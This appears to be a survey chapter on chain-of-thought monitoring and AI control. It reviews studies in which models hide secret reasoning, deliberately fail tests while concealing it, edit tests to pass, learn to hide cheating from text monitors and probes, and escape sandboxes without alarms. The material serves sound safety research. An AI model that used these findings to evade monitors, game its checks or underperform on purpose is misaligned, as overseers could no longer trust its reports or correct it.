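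Even when a task is hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning, the overseer still needs the text to mention what matters. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguished tasks that need written reasoning from those that don't, and Emmons and colleagues tested the distinction in 2025. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe Emmons and colleagues' argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. When a model can answer without writing, its text may only rationalise an answer it has already reached, which would explain why earlier studies found text that left out the real reasons. Emmons and colleagues argued that a monitor can rely on the text when the model needs it, and monitoring was perfect or close to it in their experiments.

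Bürger and colleagues think this distinction is too coarse, because a model may need to write for one part of a task and not for the part that concerns the overseer. They separate four cases, which the purchasing system can illustrate:

- The system could choose a supplier without writing anything.
- It has to write in order to compare 40 bids, but it can take the certificates into account in a single run afterwards.
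- It has to write, and its attitude to the certificates affects the comparison as it goes along, so nobody could separate the two.
- It has to spend many consecutive tokens thinking mainly about the certificates.

The researchers expect monitoring to work in the last case if the run of tokens is long enough. Their experiments concern the two cases before it. In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid conditions from patients' records. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand written answers to see how the diagnoses changed. They counted writing as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without it.

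To estimate how often a fact mattered, they used

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1},$$

where $p_1$ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ is the rate without it. If the model is right 50 percent of the time when the record states the patient's sex and 40 percent of the time when it does not, $R$ is 20 percent. At least a fifth of the correct answers then depended on that fact, since the model would not have reached them otherwise.

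The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses that needed written reasoning, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The model almost never wrote that either had affected its conclusion. It might have used these facts only at the last moment, after the written reasoning was complete. To test this, the researchers took reasoning the model had written without the fact and inserted the fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. The late insertion had 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning, where a reader would not have seen it.

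The experiments used harmless facts and models with at most 31 billion weights. They are evidence about biases rather than plans. A bias can make each of a hundred judgements slightly more favourable to Supplier X without being written down. A plan to mislead investigators has contents that the system must keep track of, so the necessity argument is much stronger against hidden plans than against hidden biases.

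Much larger models also leave influences out of their written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Longer reasoning did not close the gap with the previous model on this test.

### Hiding work that needs writing

The most direct test of the argument is to give a model a secret task that it cannot do without writing, and see whether it can hide the work. OpenAI did this by giving Astra an ordinary programming job and a secret mathematics problem, whose answer it had to conceal in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve.

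Astra solved many of the problems, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions detected the secret work every time. GPT-5.6 Sol could not evade the monitor either, and it nearly always failed some problems that it could solve when they were its only task. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot hide reasoning it needs inside text that appears to be about something else.

This is good evidence that the limit is real for current models. However, the setup favoured the monitor, which was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, and algebra is easy to notice in a programming task. A plan to weaken a program would use the same vocabulary as writing it, so the monitor might have to judge the purpose of the reasoning instead of noticing a change of subject.

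### Control over the reasoning text

The argument also depends on the text keeping its ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues expect that it will, following reasoning from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah. A model learns language by predicting what people wrote, so it should use words much as people do unless later training gives it strong incentives to use them differently. The limit on layers doesn't guarantee ordinary meaning. A network that has run out of layers must pass information through its tokens, but it could do so in a private code.

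Researchers therefore test whether models can shape their reasoning on request. CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, pairs questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented leading models' low scores as reassuring for safety.

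Six months later, the scores were no longer low. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, according to its system card, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In UK AISI's own test, the figures were 93 percent for Astra and 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In both sets of tests, control became harder as the reasoning grew longer.

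OpenAI found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it, and quite confident that the model's architecture did not cause the change. It was still investigating the cause, but found that control rose along with the ability to work without writing. A link is plausible because a model that reasons within its layers can write whatever the instruction requires.

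That may also explain why Astra can evade monitors on some tasks but not others. When OpenAI told it to do badly on a multiple-choice test and hide this, a monitor of its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Getting a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose takes very little reasoning, while the secret mathematics, which Astra could not conceal, took a lot.

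Reasoning text can also become harder to read without any attempt to control it. UK AISI found that Astra writes in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, although readers can generally follow it. The institute also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks.

### Paying for reasoning that people can read

A developer may be able to regain some visibility into a model's reasoning by having it write more. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors generally do better when the reasoning is longer, and OpenAI found the same when it ran that paper's tests on Astra. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because it wrote little reasoning, and sometimes none, leaving out the evidence a monitor needed. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote longer reasoning.

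A "monitorability tax" is the extra computation that a developer accepts in return for more readable reasoning. Suppose a model can do a job with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but a monitor needs 4,000 to judge it equally well. The model must then generate four times as many reasoning tokens. Here oversight requires the extra computation, and competition pushes developers to avoid it, as they already do when they penalise length. The extra computation also doesn't help where longer text is no more candid, as with the patient's opinion.

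A monitor also has to receive the model's written reasoning, and outside customers often get only a summary. In UK AISI's tests using long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing. The institute warned that monitoring could suffer if this happened in normal use.

Letting a monitor read a model's actions as well as its reasoning is often the easier way to improve oversight. When OpenAI simulated sabotage of its own systems, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning. Its success rate fell close to zero against a monitor that could read everything and was tuned to catch as much as possible. OpenAI's production monitor, which has to avoid raising too many alarms, sometimes failed to mark the sabotage as highest priority.

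### Changes that would remove the limit

All of this assumes that long reasoning has to pass through text, which some designs don't require. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its activations back into its first layer without turning them into a token. A looped model runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A model could also store memories as lists of numbers and load them in a later session.

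Sheffield and colleagues give rules for how each design changes opaque serial depth. Applied to the model with 4,920 steps per run, they give these results:

| Design | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|
| Writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 4,920 steps |
| Keeps notes between sessions in ordinary text | 4,920 steps |
| Runs its layers 4 times for each token | 19,680 steps |
| Passes through 100 unreadable memories in a row, one run each | 492,000 steps |
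| Takes 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 4,920,000 steps |

An overseer should therefore care much more about the format of a model's memory than about how long the memory lasts. The purchasing system could keep notes on Supplier X for years without becoming capable of longer chains of reasoning that overseers can't read, as long as it kept the notes in words. Likewise, agents that exchange activations instead of text could form one long chain of reasoning that never appears in any agent's notes.

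A model's opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable, which can be hard to decide. DiffusionGemma, a model from Google DeepMind, produces text by repeatedly refining a whole block, and passes information from each round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people cannot interpret what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

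Sheffield and colleagues wanted a figure that a developer could calculate before training begins, so they count text as readable if the model learned it from human language, even if later training makes it unintelligible. A low figure therefore rules out long reasoning in activations, but it does not establish that the text is honest or even intelligible. The researchers also warn that a shallow model trained to imitate a deeper one might pick up skills it could not have learned alone, such as concealing messages in its text.

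### What models cannot hide and what they do not happen to hide

When an overseer finds a plan in a model's notes, the model may have needed to write it down or may have done so out of habit. Researchers can test this by preventing the model from writing and checking whether it still succeeds. The model needed the notes if it fails without them. If it still succeeds, the overseer has been relying on a habit that could change with the next round of training.

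The horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 31 within one generation of models, so by this test, many tasks that once required written reasoning now involve it only out of habit. The habit is weakening too. In tests where nobody had asked Astra to conceal anything, OpenAI attributes most of the model's decline in monitorability to a lower need and a lower tendency to write out its reasoning. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less than it did without the warning, and the monitor missed attacks it would otherwise have caught. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught all of them.

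UK AISI's December findings show a similar division between short and long reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions to omit the content, and the report gives no figures for how often they do so in ordinary use.

The institute's sandbox tests suggest that long plans are easier to catch, even when nobody reads the reasoning. A plan with many steps usually leaves many traces, and an overseer needs to recognise only one in time. In the weakest sandbox, the newest model, code-named DERWENT, escaped without an alarm in 32 percent of its attempts, compared with 45 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2. But the monitor detected nearly all escapes that required the most complex operations.

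UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself. OpenAI expects that if future models lose as much monitorability as Astra did, it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the increase in control, and for monitors that read activations instead of text.

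## Whether inspection teaches a system to hide

Suppose a monitor that reads activations shows that the purchasing system represents the certificates as forged. The quickest remedy is to retrain the system with a penalty every time the monitor raises an alarm. When people only read the monitor's output, training does not reward the system for changing it. Once the output counts towards the training score, training strengthens whatever prevents alarms, including both honesty and concealment, so the absence of an alarm may reflect either one.

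Suppose an honest award scores 1, an award to Supplier X that sets off the alarm scores −1, and one that goes unnoticed scores 2. Honesty now scores higher than getting caught, but the unnoticed award still scores highest. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the system has tried, so training leads to unnoticed awards only if the system happens to make one. The result depends on how often the monitor misses such an award and how widely the system experiments.

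### Catching deception or preventing it

In 2019 a researcher argued in an online forum that tools for reading a model's internals might fail against an advanced deceptive model. People cannot understand billions of weights directly, so a tool has to condense them into a short description, which leaves things out. The researcher imagined a car-recognition model that contains a check for dim lighting. The tool leaves the check out of its description because it looks like a sensible adjustment for night photographs. But the developer plans to use the model at night, and the model uses darkness as the sign that training is over. An overseer who saw only the description would miss this, even if they were as intelligent as the model.

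The obvious objection is that a good tool would have kept the check. The researcher replied that a tool able to pick out the one branch that mattered would already understand the deception and could report it. It might be better to train a single detector from start to finish, much as developers train image generators against a network that learns to spot fakes. A commenter asked what examples such a detector would learn from, and why it would then work on real deceptive models. The researcher also conceded that nobody can train a human overseer this way.

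Hubinger agreed there is little hope of catching a model that is already working out how to fool the inspection tools. He wanted to use the tools earlier, to keep training from reaching that point. He thought a model must start caring about the longer term before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who detects that change can intervene before the model becomes deceptive. The tools then have to work only on models that training could pass through. The researcher accepted that this would help, but thought inspecting finished models was hopeless only if they were much smarter than the overseer.

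Hubinger's reply is strong if deception develops gradually through a stage that the tools can recognise. It is weaker if deception can arise from a combination of ordinary problem-solving techniques, as in "Deep Deceptiveness", because there may be no distinctive early stage. The developer also has to act on an early warning, and penalising the system based on the tool's reading brings back the original problem that the system may learn to hide from the tool.

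*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes several kinds of transparency. Inspection transparency means understanding a finished model, and training process transparency means understanding how and why its features develop. Robust-to-training transparency requires tools that stay accurate even after a developer uses their readings to train the model. Suppose a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins, and the developer penalises that reading until it disappears. If the tool is robust, the model no longer cares about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may care about them as much as before without the tool detecting it.

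Hubinger thought there had been essentially no progress on robust tools. He expected them to depend on training process transparency, because someone who knows why a training step changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model better or exploited a flaw in the tool.

A robust tool has to withstand gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Hubinger guessed that this would be easier than withstanding a deceptive model, because gradient descent is a simple process that people might learn to understand, while a deceptive model can plan. He acknowledged that it could instead be harder, because gradient descent acts on the weights directly and training uses far more computation than running the model.

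He therefore proposed checking for a precursor, such as long-term planning, in models that are not yet deceptive. This works only if deception cannot develop without the precursor. A model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself, and so behave like one that plans further ahead.

### A monitor in the reward

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares reading a model's reasoning with training on it. The researchers started by reading the reasoning of a frontier model trained on programming tasks. During training, the model discovered two ways to pass the automatic tests without doing the work, and used them in nearly every training environment. Both left recognisable traces in the code, so the researchers could count their uses afterwards.

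GPT-4o monitored a stronger model for cheating. It caught 60 percent of the cheating when given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95 percent when also given the written reasoning, with a similar rate of false alarms. For one of the two cheating methods, adding the reasoning raised the detection rate from 40 to 93 percent.

The training experiment used a less advanced model. It had to repair code so that a set of tests passed. It was able to edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted an attempt as cheating if the tests passed with the model's edits to them but failed once those edits were reversed. When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more, but it wrote about this openly. Halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

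In a second run, the model earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged no cheating. This model solved more problems properly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The penalty had reduced cheating but also led the model to hide what remained, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen little sign that the cheating continued.

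Early in training, the penalised model solved more problems than the unpenalised one and cheated no more. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also let each model try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an answer. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating became much more common in the penalised model's accepted answers, while the other model's rate stayed low. To see this happening and stop in time, a developer would need a separate measure of cheating, which many real tasks lack.

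The experiment made concealment easy because the monitor used in the reward could not see what the model did to the tests. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites Josh Levy's objection that solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding if the monitor had seen both the reasoning and the actions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating was possible only because they restricted the monitor, which they did to study pressure on the reasoning alone. Their result is therefore good evidence that training can make reasoning uninformative, but weaker evidence about monitors that also see the model's actions.

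Training can make a model's reasoning misleading even when the monitor sees only its outputs. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so a reward for the output reinforces both.

### What the activations still revealed

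Baker and colleagues used OpenAI's internal systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), presented at ICML, reproduced the effect with open models, both on programming problems that the model could solve honestly and on a task where only cheating earned the reward. After training had taught the models to fool the text monitor, simple probes on the activations behind the reasoning still caught most of the cheating. In the purchasing example, the notes would no longer mention the forgery, but a probe could still find it.

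Training penalised the model for setting off the text monitor but not the probes, so this result does not show that probes would still work if training penalised the model for setting them off too. The probes also had an advantage over the prompted monitor because they learned from labelled examples. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained probes and text classifiers on the same passages from a model's analyses of 200 pieces of code for security flaws, and the two did about equally well. The text may therefore contain signs that a prompted monitor misses, and a fair test of the probes would compare them with a text classifier trained on the same examples of cheating.

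### Training against probes

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a cheaper way to supervise a model. A developer pays for careful checking of a few answers, trains a probe on them to detect lies, and uses the probe to select which of the remaining answers to check carefully. They built a set of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained the probe on 5 percent of them. As in the purchasing example, an undetected lie scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1.

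If the probe catches a fraction $t$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately averages

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

This is below 1 whenever $t$ is more than a third. A probe that catches 60 percent of lies would reduce the average to 0.2, so honesty should be clearly the better strategy unless the model can learn which lies the probe misses.

Some models that trained on their own attempts, which lets them explore, apparently did learn to evade the probe and ended up lying more than 85 percent of the time. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, this happened when the probe caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, while models became honest when it caught more than about 80 percent. An algorithm that learns from a fixed set of answers, and so explores much less, held the lying rate below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Developers may find the higher detection rates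 expensive, because a more sensitive probe also flags more truthful answers for careful checking.

Honesty was also more likely when training kept the model close to its starting point. The algorithm maximised

$$R - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for each piece of text have moved from those of the original, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this second penalty, the KL penalty. The original model was fairly honest, so a large $\beta$ makes elaborate new ways of lying costly to learn.

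In that study the probe read the original model's activations, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its answers. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, applied a probe to the model in training, which could then also evade it by changing its activations. The model earned a reward for writing short programs that passed a test it could see, so it could cheat by returning the expected answer without doing the calculation. The researchers used hidden tests to detect this cheating. They had trained their probe on true and false statements in conversation, but before the model's training began, the probe also detected cheating in code well.

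To work out how the trained model had escaped an alarm, they gave its answers to the original model and applied a probe there too. This distinguishes four outcomes:

| Outcome | Cheats? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model, given the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Silent | Silent |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Silent | Alarm |
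| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Silent | Silent |

A model has obfuscated activations when its internals have changed so that the probe no longer detects the cheating. If the model has an obfuscated policy, its answer causes the probe to miss the cheating, usually because the answer includes text that justifies it.

Obfuscated activations appeared during ordinary reinforcement learning, before anyone penalised them. The researchers attribute this to a change in the model's beliefs, perhaps because training on the visible test teaches it that such answers are acceptable. A probe could therefore stop working even if the developer never trains on it. Obfuscated policies appeared when the researchers added the probe to the reward. Combining a stronger probe penalty with a stronger KL penalty produced more honest models, and the researchers got honest models reliably at a KL setting of 0.1.

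Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that obfuscated activations may be less worrying than feared, but that developers need proper validation to rule out obfuscated policies. The hidden tests provided that validation here. The manufacturer has no equivalent check on Supplier X, because the only way to test a certificate thoroughly is to repeat the safety tests.

The KL penalty can also have the opposite effect on written reasoning. In experiments from June 2026, models learned to cheat on programming problems so hard that they could honestly solve fewer than 2 percent of them. With the penalty, they mostly stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, probably because the penalty pulled the reasoning back towards what the original model would have written. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved this effect. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, models could usually find an honest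 solution, so the penalty could keep them honest by keeping them close to the original model. When a model can succeed only by cheating, the penalty may just lead it to cheat without writing about it.

### How much pressure each use creates

A developer can use a detector to set the reward, to choose between finished training runs, to decide when to investigate what went wrong, or to decide when to stop. Each use puts less pressure on the model to hide than the one before, though every use creates some.

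A detector used in the reward affects every training step. The case for using it there is that all training already rewards imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour. Neel Nanda, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, adds that some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easiest to specify from a model's internals. The case against is that the developer loses the detector as a measuring tool. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi says that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on the tools that analyse that process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a milder norm, that developers prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else equal.

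*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* gives a way to weigh the two. Let $p_A$ be the chance that training produces an aligned model, $p_W$ the chance of a deceptive model that the monitor detects, and $p_S$ the chance of one that it does not. Suppose these are 60, 30 and 10 percent. If a penalty removes the detectable models and has no other effect, the chance of an aligned model rises to 86 percent, but the chance of an undetectable deceiver also rises, to 14 percent. The penalty avoids this only if it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable deceivers by at least

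$$1 + \frac{p_W}{p_A},$$

which is 1.5 here. If $p_W$ were 60 percent and $p_A$ 30 percent, the factor would have to be 3. Frequent alarms across separate runs are therefore a reason for more caution about penalising them. Nobody knows how to measure this factor reliably, and one reply warned that companies would have an incentive to declare success once the reasoning looked clean.

A developer can limit the damage by keeping some detectors out of training. Nanda expects that after training against a fixed probe, a developer could probably fit a new probe that works. Refitting the probe every hundred steps during training would make the penalty more effective, but might leave nothing that any simple probe could detect.

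**Choosing between runs** uses the detector only after training. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott imagines a developer whose training methods produce an aligned model 10 percent of the time. The detector passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights can turn a fail into a pass. If the detector is part of the reward, training will probably make that change, and the chance of an aligned model stays near 10 percent.

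If the developer instead discards every model that fails and starts again with a different method, 100 runs produce 9 aligned models that pass and 9 misaligned ones that pass, so a passing model has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. This takes more computation, because only 18 percent of runs pass and the developer needs between five and six full runs on average to get a passing model.

The advantage shrinks with a weaker test. If 1 percent of runs are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability of alignment to just 2 percent. Commenters pointed out that training methods tend to succeed or fail together, so trying another one may not help. Real developers also learn from each result, so their methods gradually become fitted to the test.

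In **diagnosis**, developers respond to an alarm by looking for its cause. Baker and colleagues did this during the frontier run, when they fixed the weaknesses in the training tasks that their monitor had exposed. Such fixes remove the reward for cheating, so the model has less to hide. But developers fix only what the monitor finds. Any cheating that never appears in the reasoning keeps earning rewards, and repeated repairs could slowly favour it. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect. Developers could also teach the model the general principle behind a failure, which seems less likely to produce concealment than penalising each alarm.

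Stopping a training run when a detector raises an alarm puts the least pressure on the model to hide, because the alarm doesn't change how the model learns. One researcher suggested reserving the best detectors for this purpose. But it is hard to get anyone to act, because stopping is expensive and, as Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues, readings of a model's internals will probably not persuade enough people. If a probe indicated fraud by a manufacturer's AI purchasing system, for example, the directors would want to see the forged certificate before they cancelled a profitable contract. Stopping also becomes a way of choosing between runs if the developer keeps restarting until the detector raises no alarm.

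These distinctions help only if developers know how they are using the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to Anthropic's reward system in about 8 percent of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. At that rate, a random check of 100 episodes would almost certainly have included an affected one.

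OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models, including in 1.5 percent of the affected part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Its own tests found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted this and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern. The remaining concern is that a model may have mentioned misaligned goals very occasionally and then learned to stop, which the usual tests would not detect. The review put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent.

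### How cheap the hiding was

In the OpenAI experiment, hiding did not visibly reduce performance, since the model that learned to conceal its cheating also solved more problems properly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that models made honest by strong enough penalties did about as well as models that had never had an incentive to cheat. Developers therefore cannot count on poor performance to expose concealment, but they also need not expect to lose much performance by training for honesty.

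None of these experiments measured the overhead factor $k$. It was probably close to 1, because the cheating took so little thought. Returning a fixed answer or editing a test takes a line or two of code, and a model can choose to do either without written reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder to hide, because it would take a plan long enough to need written reasoning.

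Concealment emerged within a single run, so the training needed was modest, and it could be small by the standards of current developers. Redwood Research points out that even a tiny fraction of a frontier model's reinforcement learning may exceed the total in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines. However, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites Google DeepMind work which found that models struggle to learn to satisfy a reward for their reasoning when it conflicts with the reward for their output.

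A detector could stop working once its output became part of the reward, and in *The Obfuscation Atlas* a probe could also stop working under ordinary reinforcement learning. But probes still caught the cheating when training had penalised what the text monitor flagged, and hidden tests exposed cheating that got past a probe. Hiding from one known detector was easy in these experiments, but they give much less reason to think that hiding from several at once would be easy.

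Anthropic tested a combination of two monitors by training Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant flaws in code without alerting them. The model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often against a monitor that read only the code, and against one that also read the reasoning, but it could not do so against both together. That model dates from early 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has far more control over what it writes, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment on a current model before relying on the result.
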